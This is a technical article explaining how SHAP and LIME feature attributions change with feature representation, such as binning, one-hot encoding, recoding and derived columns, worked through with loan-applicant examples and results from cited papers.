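# How feature-attribution explanations depend on the way features are represented

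## What do a feature attribution and an interpretable representation consist of?

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. Two well-known methods are SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings, and LIME, which fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around a single case. Both start from features that someone has already chosen and coded, and both can give different numbers if the features are coded differently.

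*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical loan applicant, Ann, who is 30. The lender's model turns her down, and an explanation that uses her age in years ranks age as very important. Worried about a lawsuit, the lender groups ages into "below 50" and "50 and above" and recomputes the explanation for the same model and the same refusal. Age now appears unimportant. The paper finds the same effect in a real person's record from ACS Income, a dataset built from US census surveys. When age was divided into 12 bands of equal width, it fell from first to fifth in importance among the features, although the model and the explainer stayed the same.

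### Sharing out a prediction

The Shapley value dates from 1953, when the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed it as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Let the staff arrive one at a time, note how much the profit rises when a given employee walks in, and average that rise over every possible order of arrival. The average is the employee's share. To explain a model, one treats the features as the employees (the "players") and the prediction as the profit:

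$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. $S$ ranges over every group of features that excludes $i$, and $|S|$ is the size of the group. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, so the term in square brackets is the change in expected output from also learning feature $i$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

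The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the value of $v$ for the empty group, which is the expected output when no features are known. Interchangeable features get equal attributions, and a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero. If two games are added together, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two games. Shapley proved that no other rule has all of these properties, and people often cite this proof as the reason to trust SHAP.

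The proof applies once $v$ exists, though, and a model does not come with a $v$. Feature $i$ is "present" when the model gets its actual value. But most models cannot run on a row with holes in it, so "absent" features need values from somewhere. The usual source is a set of reference rows, the background data. In the marginal value function, one keeps the known features at the values of the case under explanation, fills in the others from each background row in turn, and averages the outputs:

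$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{z \in B} f(x_S,\, z_{\bar S})$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the case, $B$ the set of background rows, $z$ one of them, and $\bar S$ the features outside $S$.

The example of Hwang and colleagues has four people: Ann (30, bachelor's degree), Bob (40, bachelor's), Cat (50, high school) and Dan (40, master's). The model refuses Ann and approves the rest. Suppose it approves anyone who is at least 35 or has a master's degree. With the four people as the background data, and an approval counted as 1 and a refusal as 0, the feature attribution for Ann's refusal can be calculated by hand.

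| Features fixed at Ann's values | Rows that go into the model | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| none | the four people as they are | 3/4 |
| age | age 30 with bachelor's, bachelor's, high school, master's | 1/4 |
| education | bachelor's with age 30, 40, 50, 40 | 3/4 |
| both | Ann's own row | 0 |

Two features can be added in two orders, each with weight 1/2. If age comes first, the output moves from 3/4 to 1/4, a change of −1/2. If age comes second, the output moves from 3/4 to 0, a change of −3/4. Age's attribution is the average of these changes, −5/8. Education changes nothing when it comes first and moves the output from 1/4 to 0 when it comes second, so its attribution is −1/8. The two attributions sum to −3/4, which is Ann's output of 0 minus the average output of 3/4.

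If we replace the background with four people who have the same degrees but are all 30, the attribution for age drops to zero and the one for education goes to −1/4. Ann and the model are the same, and only the people she is compared with have changed. For this reason, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, count the background data as part of the definition of the quantity, though many users would take it for a technical setting. SHAP's tutorials often use 100 background rows, and drawing a different 100 can change the explanation.

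### Two ways to fill in what is missing

The second line of Ann's table includes a 30-year-old with a master's degree, and there is no such person in the data. Marginal filling-in does this all the time, because it ignores how features go together. *RelShap* (2026) describes the resulting rows as possibly lying "off the data manifold", that is, outside the region where real cases occur. The alternative is the conditional value function, which averages only over cases that share the known values:

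$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,]$$

where $X$ is a case drawn at random from the data. The two versions are sure to agree only when the features are independent of each other.

In a setup from *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), two yes/no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 1 half of the time and always equal each other. One model computes $x_1 + x_2$, and a second computes $2x_1$, ignoring $x_2$. The two models give the same output on every case that can occur. For the case (1, 1), the marginal version attributes 1/2 to each feature in the first model, but 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$ in the second. The conditional version attributes 1/2 to each feature in both models, because learning either feature reveals the other. Marginal attributions therefore describe the formula inside the model, while conditional attributions describe what each feature reveals about the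 output.

People disagree about which of these an explanation should do. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) objects to crediting features that the model never uses. In its example, a linear model trained on a diabetes dataset of 442 patients used three of the ten features, but the conditional version still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. In a fairness audit, this could make a model appear to use a protected feature when it does not. But Chen and colleagues point out that crediting unused features can also expose a model that relies on a protected feature through a stand-in. Both points seem right, and they concern different uses.

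The conditional version is also much harder to compute. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in the data will have exactly that height, so there is almost nothing to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case, in which none of a person's values occurs anywhere else in the data. The first feature in any order then identifies the person and gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same share, whatever the model. One can count near matches as matches, but then someone has to choose how near they must be, and the attributions depend on that choice.

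*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defined the value function with the conditional expectation, then approximated this with the marginal expectation by assuming that features are independent. Practitioners have mostly used the approximation. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use the marginal value function by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

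### Binning and one-hot encoding

The lender's trick with Ann's age was binning: replacing a number by the range it falls in. The other routine operation on tables is one-hot encoding, which replaces a column of categories by one yes-or-no column per category. Many models accept only numbers, so a column such as education often has to go through it. Here are both, on the same four people:

| | Age | Age band | Education | High school? | Bachelor's? | Master's? |
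|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | below 50 | bachelor's | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 40 | below 50 | bachelor's | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 50 | 50 and above | high school | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 40 | below 50 | master's | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Binning loses information, since nobody can tell Ann from Bob or Dan by the band alone. How much is lost depends on where the boundaries go. Equal-width bins cover equal stretches of the scale, while equal-depth bins (also called quantile bins) hold roughly equal numbers of people, so the two methods can group the same person with different people. One-hot encoding loses no information because the original category is easy to read back. But it turns one column into three, which count as three players in the Shapley formula instead of one unless someone sets the explainer to group them.

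### LIME, step by step

LIME needs its units before it can do anything else. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented it as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. The procedure goes like this:

1. Choose the units. For a text these are words, and for an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as super-pixels. The case under explanation becomes a row of ones, because all its units are present.
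2. Make many variants of the case by switching some of the ones to zeros at random.
3. Turn each variant back into an input for the model and record the output. For a text this means deleting words. An image cannot have holes, so LIME paints over the missing patches.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the ones and zeros, with close variants counting for more.
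6. Read off the coefficients. These are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that makes

$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible. Each variant appears twice, as $z'$ in ones and zeros and as $z$ in the form that the model $f$ takes. The weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance from the original $x$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight fades. A cap on the number of units with non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short.

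Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the words with large coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. The explanation was useful because its units were words that a person could recognise as irrelevant.

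Tabular data has no words to delete, so LIME has to construct its units another way. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the method in *Explaining the Explainer*. LIME divides each numerical column into bins (by default four, split at the quartiles). To generate a complete new row for the model, it picks a bin at random in each column and draws a number from within that bin. For the linear fit, LIME replaces each value in the new row with 1 if it falls in the same bin as the original case's value and with 0 otherwise.

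Suppose a product has 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams, and the bins are below 40, from 40 to 80, and 80 upwards (adapted from Sokol and Flach, 2024, *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*). A variant with 45 grams counts as 1 because it falls in the same bin as the product. Variants with 10 and 95 grams both count as 0, though one has hardly any sugar and the other is nearly all sugar. The coefficient therefore measures the effect of being between 40 and 80 rather than outside that range. SHAP on the same column in grams would compare 70 with the values in the background data, so the two methods' values for "sugar" can measure rather different things.

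### Three representations under one name

"The features" can mean at least three things: what the model receives, what the explainer switches on and off, and what the reader sees. These are easy to tell apart in a text classifier. The model may receive word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. LIME switches whole words on and off, and the reader sees the original sentence with some words highlighted. In tabular data, all three can be the same columns, which is probably why it is easy to forget that they are separate choices.

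Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pyreal*, built a software library around this distinction. They name the three feature spaces model-ready, algorithm-ready and interpretable, and add a fourth, the original space, for the data as it first arrives. In their example, a model predicts house prices in California. An explanation using the model's features gives a median income of 1.23, because the income column was rescaled, and lists "inland" and "near bay" as separate yes-or-no entries. The converted explanation gives an income of 34,231 dollars for a block near the bay in San Bruno. In an earlier paper from the same group, *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue that this kind of conversion for human readers is as essential as preparing data for the model.

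The effect on the attribution depends on which of the three the lender changes. Suppose the lender computes Ann's attribution with age in years, then writes "below 50" on the chart instead of "30". Only the display has changed, so age keeps its attribution of −5/8. If the lender instead bins age before SHAP runs, the model still needs an age in years, so the lender has to choose a number to represent each band. In the ACS Income example, Hwang and colleagues used the median age of the people in the band. For Ann, Bob and Dan, the median is 40. Every row that goes into the model now has an age of at least 40, so every output is an approval and the attribution of age is zero.

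In this toy version, Ann's own row now has an age of 40 too, so the calculation explains an approval that she never got. With bins this coarse, an auditor who compared the explained output with the real decision would notice at once. The ACS Income case is more worrying because the attributions still pointed to the model's actual decision after the binning, so this comparison would not have revealed the drop from first place to fifth.

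These terms come from the papers that introduced the two methods. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished features from "interpretable data representations", writing $x$ for the case as the model receives it and $x'$ for its version in ones and zeros. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, credit LIME with introducing the idea to explainers that imitate a complex model with a simple one, and with making such explainers usable on text and images as well as tables. For tables, Sokol and Flach suggest that an interpretable representation may not be needed if the columns are already understandable.

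A year after LIME, Lundberg and Lee wrote of "simplified inputs" and counted $M$ "simplified input features". In their framework an explanation has the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

where each $z'_i$ is 1 or 0, $\phi_0$ is the starting value with everything switched off, and a mapping $h_x$ turns the ones and zeros back into an input for the model. Their central theorem is that only one set of $\phi_i$ satisfies three properties they consider desirable, and they state it "for a given simplified input mapping". The theorem does not single out a mapping. Years or bands, one education column or three: whoever sets up the explanation makes those choices before the uniqueness result applies.

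## Which recodings change a Shapley attribution?

Some of those choices don't change the attributions. The lender could store Ann's age in months, as a year of birth or as a meaningless code, and with a little care age would keep its attribution of −5/8. Rounding ages to bands usually does change the attributions. So can replacing one column with a combination of two, even when the old columns can be worked out from the new ones. In each case, the result depends on the rows that the explainer puts into the model.

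### Recoding one column at a time

Suppose the lender converts every age in the table from years to months and adds a step before the model that divides the age by 12. Each row that SHAP builds from Ann's values and the background data is now the same as an old row, except that the age is in months. The added step converts the age back to years, so the model's outputs, their averages and the attributions all stay the same. The lender could even use codes that change the order of the ages, such as 7 for 30, 2 for 40 and 9 for 50, as long as the added step can convert each code back to the original age.

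Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, state the general result as their Proposition 2.1. Give each feature $X_i$ its own one-to-one recoding $\tau_i$, so that the new feature is $U_i = \tau_i(X_i)$, and let a new model $\tilde f$ undo the recoding before it predicts:

$$\tilde f(U_1, \dots, U_n) = f\bigl(\tau_1^{-1}(U_1), \dots, \tau_n^{-1}(U_n)\bigr)$$

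Then the attribution of $U_i$ under $\tilde f$ equals the attribution of $X_i$ under $f$, for every feature.

They prove this for the conditional value function. Someone who learns that Ann is 360 months old knows exactly as much as someone who learns that she is 30, and the same people in the data match her. So for every group of features $S$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde f(U) \mid U_S = u_S] = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

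Both sides are $v(S)$, one in the new coding and one in the old. The Shapley formula contains nothing about the features except the values of $v$, so the attributions are equal too. (Amoukou and colleagues work with the densities of continuous features and therefore assume that each $\tau_i$ is smooth. For a finite table, one-to-one is enough.) The marginal version is even easier, because the two models agree on each constructed row separately:

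$$\tilde f\bigl(\tau_S(x_S),\, \tau_{\bar S}(z_{\bar S})\bigr) = f(x_S,\, z_{\bar S})$$

where $z$ is a background row, as before.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, had already shown that invertible transformations of any or all of the inputs also leave a related set of Shapley values unchanged. These values divide up the variance of a function's output over a whole population, whereas SHAP divides up a single prediction.

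The proposition is guaranteed only when its conditions hold, and a routine pipeline can easily break them. One condition is that the background data must go through the same recoding as the case. Many explainers accept a single reference row, or baseline, in place of a background dataset, and a common choice is a row of zeros, but zero can represent different values in different codes. Sundararajan and Najmi require that an attribution not depend on whether temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and their formal requirement converts the baseline along with the case. If someone enters 0 as the baseline on both scales, the case is compared with the freezing point of water in the Celsius run and with about −18 °C in the Fahrenheit run.

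Chen and colleagues give an example in which a linear model uses height, weight and gender to make a prediction for a man, and the baseline is all zeros. Gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the model makes the same prediction for him in both cases. The attribution changes because the all-zeros baseline represents a man under the first coding and a woman under the second.

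Recoding one feature can change the Shapley attributions of others. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider a model that multiplies two features, $f = x_1x_2$, and explain its output for the case (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. From a baseline of (1, 0), $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. Suppose an engineer swaps 0 and 1 in the code for $x_1$ but leaves the baseline at zeros. That baseline is (1, 0) in the old code, so the attribution of $x_2$ doubles, although only the coding of $x_1$ changed.

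Chen and colleagues find that using the average row as the baseline solves the problem for gender. This works because flipping a 0/1 code is a straight-line transformation, like changing Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the average of the recoded values is the recoded average. Logarithms do not have this property. In an invented example, the score is age divided by 100. The four people from the lender's example are 30, 40, 50 and 40, so the average age is 40 and Ann's age gets an attribution of 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. If the lender stores the logarithm of age and uses the average logarithm as the baseline, the baseline person is about 39.4 years old, and Ann's age gets −0.094. If the lender uses all four people as the background instead, Ann's age gets −0.10 under either coding.

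The predictions must also stay the same, another condition that is easy to break, and this rules out retraining. Amoukou and colleagues state that a model trained on recoded data is in general a different model, which the proposition does not cover. A 2023 blog post from the Netherlands eScience Center warns that SHAP values for preprocessed features may not represent the original features, except after certain straight-line changes such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. The warning is sound for retrained models, which the post's argument is about. When the model is held fixed, the exception is much too narrow, because taking logarithms or shuffling codes also leaves the attributions unchanged.

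Even the exception can fail if the model is retrained. A regression that penalises large coefficients gives different predictions for income in dollars and income in thousands of dollars, because the coefficient for thousands of dollars must be a thousand times larger to have the same effect. Decision trees are less sensitive because their splits depend on the order of the values. Taking logarithms hardly affects them, but the codes 7, 2 and 9 would put the 40-year-olds before the 30-year-olds and could produce a quite different tree.

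### Slopes depend on the scale

One-to-one recoding does not change Shapley values, which gives them an advantage over gradients. A gradient measures how steeply the output rises with a feature, so it depends on the feature's units. In the invented score, the gradient for age is 0.01 per year, or about 0.0008 per month, and recording age in days can push it down a ranking of features by gradient. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is the slope times the person's distance from the average, so the units cancel. For someone 10 years younger than average, the value is 0.01 × −10 = −0.10 with age in years and (0.01/12) × −120 = −0.10 with age in months.

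Owen and Prieur give an extreme example, $f = 10^6x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is always exactly a million times $x_2$. Judged by gradients, $x_1$ is a million times as important as $x_2$, but their Shapley values are equal because either input determines the other and hence the output. This equality depends on using conditional expectations; the marginal version would give almost all the credit to $x_1$, which has nearly all the weight in the formula. Recoding a single column one-to-one doesn't change the attributions in either version, but a one-to-one relationship between two columns guarantees equal credit only in the conditional version.

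LIME can also report a slope. Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that when LIME's internal binning is switched off, its coefficient for a numerical feature is a slope per standard deviation of the training data. Simple changes of unit don't affect this coefficient, because going from years to months divides the slope by 12 and multiplies the standard deviation by 12. With the four people as training data, the coefficient for the invented score would be about 0.071 in either unit. Taking logarithms does change it. If LIME considers only ages very close to Ann's, the coefficient drops to about 0.054, while the Shapley value stays at −0.10.

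### Binning

Binning also changes one column at a time, but the exact age can't be recovered from the band. When the lender bins ages before passing them to an unchanged model, we can describe what SHAP explains in two ways. In the first, SHAP explains a new model, made up of the binning step and the old model, using the real Ann and the real background. In the second, it explains the old model, using an Ann of a different age and a background of people whose ages have also changed.

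Patel proves that for KernelSHAP the two descriptions give identical numbers. KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that works on any model: it tries out groups of features and finds the attributions by a weighted regression on the outputs. If $q$ is the binning step, $x$ the case and $B$ the background, then

$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f \circ q,\; x,\; B) = \text{KernelSHAP}(f,\; q(x),\; q(B))$$

where $f \circ q$ means "bin first, then apply the model". The proof is that it does not matter whether one combines two people's rows and then bins the ages or bins the ages and then combines the rows. The model receives the same row either way. This makes the identity exact for the sampled estimates too, as long as both runs try the same groups of features. Patel checked it on 12 people from UCI Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, with two different binnings, and the largest difference was exactly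 zero.

The identity makes the effect of binning easy to calculate. Suppose the lender replaces every age under 50 with 40 and every other age with 50, but keeps the invented score of age divided by 100. Age is the only feature, so its attribution is the person's score minus the average score.

| | Age | Score | Attribution | Binned age | Score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 40 | 0.40 | −0.025 |
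| Bob | 40 | 0.40 | 0 | 40 | 0.40 | −0.025 |
| Cat | 50 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 50 | 0.50 | +0.075 |
| Dan | 40 | 0.40 | 0 | 40 | 0.40 | −0.025 |
| Average | 40 | 0.40 | | 42.5 | 0.425 | |

Binning raises Ann's attribution by 0.075, from −0.10 to −0.025, because her own score rises by 0.10 and the average subtracted from it rises by 0.025. Bob's attribution falls from zero to −0.025, even though binning changes neither his age nor his score, because Ann is part of the background and the increase in her recorded age raises the average.

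The number that stands for each band also matters. If the lender used the average age of the people in each band (36⅔ for Ann, Bob and Dan), the average score would stay at 0.40. Ann's attribution would be −0.033, and the whole shift would come from the change in her own score.

With two or more features, a recoding can change the attributions without changing any real person's prediction. For example, the earlier model, which refuses Ann and approves the others, might approve anyone who is at least 35, and also anyone with a master's degree who is at least 28. For the four people, this rule gives the same attributions as before: −5/8 for Ann's age and −1/8 for her education. If the lender then replaces ages under 35 with 25 and all other ages with 45, the model still refuses Ann and approves Bob, Cat and Dan, but Ann's attributions become −3/4 for age and 0 for education.

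The attribution changes because SHAP measures the effect of age by combining Ann's age with Dan's master's degree. The model approves this combination at 30 and refuses it at 25, so the average output with age known drops from 1/4 to 0. None of the four people is a 30-year-old with a master's degree, so checking the predictions for real people would not reveal this difference.

Binning can also be harmless. If the model's only age threshold is 35, as it was originally, bands that meet at 35 leave every output unchanged, including the outputs for made-up combinations, and age keeps its −5/8. The bands discard only age information that the model never used. A random forest has hundreds of trees and usually many age thresholds, so some thresholds will almost certainly fall inside coarse bands. Patel's coarsest equal-width binning gave the model an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41.

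Patel says the experiment's main limitation is that it cannot separate the change in representation from the change in what the model receives. With KernelSHAP, there is no separate effect of representation to find, because the attributions depend only on the model's outputs for the rows it builds. If binning changes none of those outputs, the attributions cannot change either. When someone bins a column before passing it to a fixed model and the KernelSHAP values change by more than the sampling noise, the model's output must have changed for some of those rows, perhaps only for ones that match no real person.

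Binning can change the attribution in the conditional version, because it also changes who counts as a match. Suppose the model ignores age and outputs 1 for people with a master's degree and 0 for everyone else. The marginal attribution of Ann's age is zero, with or without bands. The average output is 1/4. In the conditional version with ages in years, learning that Ann is 30 lowers this to 0, since she is the only 30-year-old. Once her bachelor's degree is known, her age adds nothing. The attribution of age is the average of −1/4 and 0, or −1/8.

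With the bands "below 50" and "50 and above", Ann's band contains her, Bob and Dan, and one of the three has a master's degree. Learning the band raises the average output from 1/4 to 1/3, and the attribution of age becomes +1/24. The sign has flipped for a feature that the model does not use, even though the model's outputs have not changed. Patel's two descriptions give different attributions here too. If the binning happens only inside the model and the explainer still matches people on their exact ages, the attribution remains −1/8. The mechanism does not depend on the size of the table, though four people are far too few to estimate conditional expectations.

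LIME also gives different results for the two descriptions. When binning is part of the model, LIME generates its variants from the raw data and fits a line to the raw ages, but the model bins those ages before scoring them, so the outputs change in steps. The invented score with a step at 50 is flat around Ann's age, so LIME finds a slope of zero for age if its neighbourhood stays below 50. When LIME is given the original model, Ann's binned data and binned training data, it samples ages around the binned values and finds the usual slope of 0.01 per year. Patel ran LIME both ways on the same people and found that the coefficients differed by up to 0.016, which is small, but KernelSHAP showed no difference.

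Patel gives another reason why the two methods may respond differently to binning. If the gap between the prediction and the average prediction changes, at least one Shapley value must change. LIME's linear model has an intercept that can absorb a change in the output, leaving the coefficients the same. So if a LIME coefficient hardly changes after binning, this may be due more to how LIME fits its model than to any useful robustness.

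### Columns that combine other columns

Suppose a lender scores applicants by income minus debt, in thousands of dollars. An applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 30, and the averages in the background data are 40 and 10. The applicant's score is 20 and the average score is 30, so the attributions must add up to −10. Income is 10 above average, so its attribution is +10, and debt is 20 above average, so its attribution is −20.

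Another lender uses the same score but stores it in its own column, called surplus, next to income. No information is lost, because debt equals income minus surplus. With these columns, the model just returns the surplus, so the marginal attribution is 0 for income and −10 for surplus.

Both lenders give every applicant the same score. But if they wrote to this applicant based on the attributions, one would cite income as a point in the applicant's favour and the other would list it as irrelevant, even though both had calculated the Shapley values correctly.

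*Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) gives the general method for this kind of change, with the aim of explaining models with huge numbers of inputs in terms of a few meaningful features. One defines a function $\tilde x(z)$ that turns the new features $z$ back into the model's inputs, and calculates Shapley values for $f(\tilde x(z))$ instead of $f(x)$. For the lenders, $\tilde x$ turns (income, surplus) into (income, income − surplus).

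Proposition 2.1 does not cover this recoding. The recoding is one-to-one for the pair of columns, but the proposition requires each column to have its own recoding. Recovering the debt takes both columns, and SHAP fills them from different people. Suppose a background person has the average values: an income of 40, a debt of 10 and a surplus of 30. If SHAP combines the applicant's income of 50 with that person's surplus of 30, the row describes somebody with a debt of 20, which is neither the applicant's debt nor the background person's. Raising income with debt held fixed changes the score, but raising income with surplus held fixed also raises debt by the same amount, which leaves the score unchanged. The attribution of income therefore depends on whether the other column is debt or surplus, even though the income column is the same in both cases.

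The conditional version reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose income and debt are independent in the population.

| Columns | Version | Income | Other column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | marginal | +10 | −20 |
| Income and surplus | marginal | 0 | −10 |
| Income and debt | conditional | +10 | −20 |
| Income and surplus | conditional | +5 | −15 |

The +5 is an average over the two possible orders. If income comes first, learning that it is 50 raises the expected score from 30 to 40, because people with that income have an average debt of 10. This step doesn't involve the other column, so income adds 10 whether that column is surplus or debt. If income comes second, it adds nothing after surplus, because the score is already known, but it would add 10 after debt. Changing the other column can therefore affect only half of income's conditional attribution, whereas it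 can affect all of income's marginal attribution.

The table also shows that whether marginal and conditional values differ depends on the choice of columns. The two versions agree for income and debt because those columns are independent. They disagree for income and surplus because people with higher incomes have higher surpluses on average, so those columns are not independent. A team that checks its columns for correlation and decides that either version will do would have to check again after adding a derived column.

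By replacing the debt column with debt minus $k$ times income and choosing $k$, the lender can give income any marginal attribution without changing a single score. The score is then $(1-k)$ times income minus the new column, so the marginal attribution of income is $10(1-k)$. With $k = 0.4$, the column is the amount by which debt exceeds 40% of income, which is a sensible thing for a lender to record, and income gets +6. With $k = 1$, the column is the surplus with its sign reversed, and income gets 0. With $k = 2$, income gets −10 and appears to count against the applicant.

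Standard preprocessing can produce columns as strange as debt minus twice income. Principal component analysis, for example, replaces a set of numerical columns with weighted sums of all of them. The Netherlands eScience Center's post notes that the original features are then gone, and warns against converting the SHAP values of processed features back into values for the originals, since the results will probably no longer add up to the right total. If the raw table still exists, it is safer for the lender to treat the component step as part of the model and run the explainer on the whole pipeline, from income and debt to the final score. This gives income +10 and debt −20 whatever the pipeline does to the columns in between, though it does not settle whether income and debt were the right columns to start from.

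Proposition 2.1 offers another way to keep the attribution from changing, because Amoukou and colleagues allow each "feature" to be a vector of numbers. If the explainer treats income and debt as a single player, it always takes both values from the same person, and swapping debt for surplus is then a one-to-one recoding of that player. The pair gets −10 before and after the swap, but the applicant doesn't learn how much of that was due to income and how much to debt.

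## Why does splitting or merging columns change the credit?

One-hot encoding causes the same problem as the income and debt columns, and it is harder to avoid because many models need it. It replaces one player with several, one for each new column. An explainer that does not group these columns fills in each one separately, so the feature's total credit can grow or shrink.

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) for people who have both a permanent job and a clean credit record, and 0 (refuse) for everyone else. An applicant has both. The background data is a single reference person with a temporary job and a past default. Giving the reference person only the applicant's job or only the applicant's record leaves the output at 0, while giving them both raises it to 1. The feature changed second therefore gets all the credit. Each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders,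 so each gets an average credit of 1/2.

The lender now encodes job as two columns, "permanent?" and "temporary?". The applicant has 1 and 0 in these columns, and the reference person has 0 and 1. Suppose the new model approves people if "permanent?" is 1, "temporary?" is 0 and the record is clean. It makes the same decision as before for every real person. The output now changes only when all three columns have the applicant's values, so in each order the last column to switch gets all the credit. Each column is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. If the lender adds up the credit for the two job columns, job gets 2/3 and the credit record gets 1/3.

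If P and T are the job columns and R is the record, the six orders are PTR, TPR, PRT, TRP, RPT and RTP. Job gets the credit in the last four. In PRT and TRP, the record comes between the two halves of job, which could not happen when job was a single column. Without those two orders, job would get the credit in two of the remaining four, which is the original 1/2.

### Rows that cannot exist

In the order PRT, the explainer first takes "permanent?" from the applicant and leaves "temporary?" at the reference person's value. Both columns are then 1, which describes someone whose only job is both permanent and temporary. In the order TRP, it takes "temporary?" first, so both columns are 0. With an occupation feature, the same procedure produces rows describing people who are both nurses and drivers, or who have no occupation.

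No such rows occur in the training data, so nothing in the data determines what the model does with them. There are four ways to complete the lender's rule, all of which agree on every person who can exist:

| The model approves people with a clean record if | Job, summed | Record |
|---|---|---|
| "permanent?" is 1 and "temporary?" is 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| "permanent?" is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "temporary?" is 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
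| "permanent?" is 1 or "temporary?" is 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A lender could therefore report job as twice as important as the credit record, or half as important, depending on what the model happens to output for people who cannot exist. Amoukou and colleagues find this gap in their theory and, by convention, set the output to 0 for any row with two categories at once.

Their theory uses dummy encoding, a variant of one-hot encoding that drops one column because the others imply it. A row of zeros then describes a real person in the dropped category. Suppose there is a third kind of job, self-employment, and the lender drops its column. When the explainer compares the permanent employee with the temporary one, one of the intermediate rows it builds now describes a self-employed person. If the model refuses self-employed people, job gets a credit of 2/3. If it approves those with clean records,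 job gets 1/2. The explanation therefore depends on how the model treats self-employed people, even though neither person being compared is self-employed. Dropping "temporary?" instead gives 1/2 either way, because the two people then differ in only one job column.

The conditional value function gives no weight to impossible rows, but adding up the columns' credit still gives the wrong total. Suppose half of all applicants have permanent jobs, half have clean records, and the two features are independent. With a single job column, job and record get 3/8 each. With two, learning either job column reveals the other, so the second adds nothing. Each job column gets 1/6, which lowers the job's total credit to 1/3 and raises the record's to 5/12. The job loses credit because either column reveals it, so it tends to become known earlier in the order, when it raises the expected output by less.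 Learning the job first raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, whereas learning it after the record raises the output from 1/2 to 1.

### Treating the columns as one player

The direct remedy is to make the explainer add or remove all the columns of a feature together. For a group of columns $C$ among $n$ columns in total, the grouped Shapley value is

$$\phi_C = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus C} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|C|-|S|)!}{(n-|C|+1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup C) - v(S)\bigr]$$

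This is the ordinary formula with the $|C|$ columns counted as a single player. In the lender example, job gets a credit of 1/2 under all four rules in the table, because both job columns now always come from the same person and the explainer never builds an impossible row.

Proposition 2.2 of Amoukou and colleagues states the general result. Let $f$ be a model of a numerical feature $X$ and a categorical feature $Z$ with $K$ categories, and let $\tilde f$ be the same model rewritten to take $X$ and the dummy columns $Z_1, \dots, Z_{K-1}$. If the dummy columns form one player, then

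$$\phi_{\{Z_1,\dots,Z_{K-1}\}}(\tilde f) = \phi_Z(f) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi_X(\tilde f) = \phi_X(f)$$

The proof works like the one for recoding a single column. Knowing all the dummy columns is the same as knowing the category, so every value of $v$ that the formula uses stays the same.

If each column is a separate player, the only guarantee is that all the attributions still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. If the attributions of $Z$'s dummy columns add up to too much, the attribution of $X$ must be too low by the same amount. So someone who cares only about the numerical features still has to group the dummy columns of each categorical feature. Yet adding up the columns was common practice when Amoukou and colleagues wrote, and they describe it as the only option TreeSHAP offered for categorical features.

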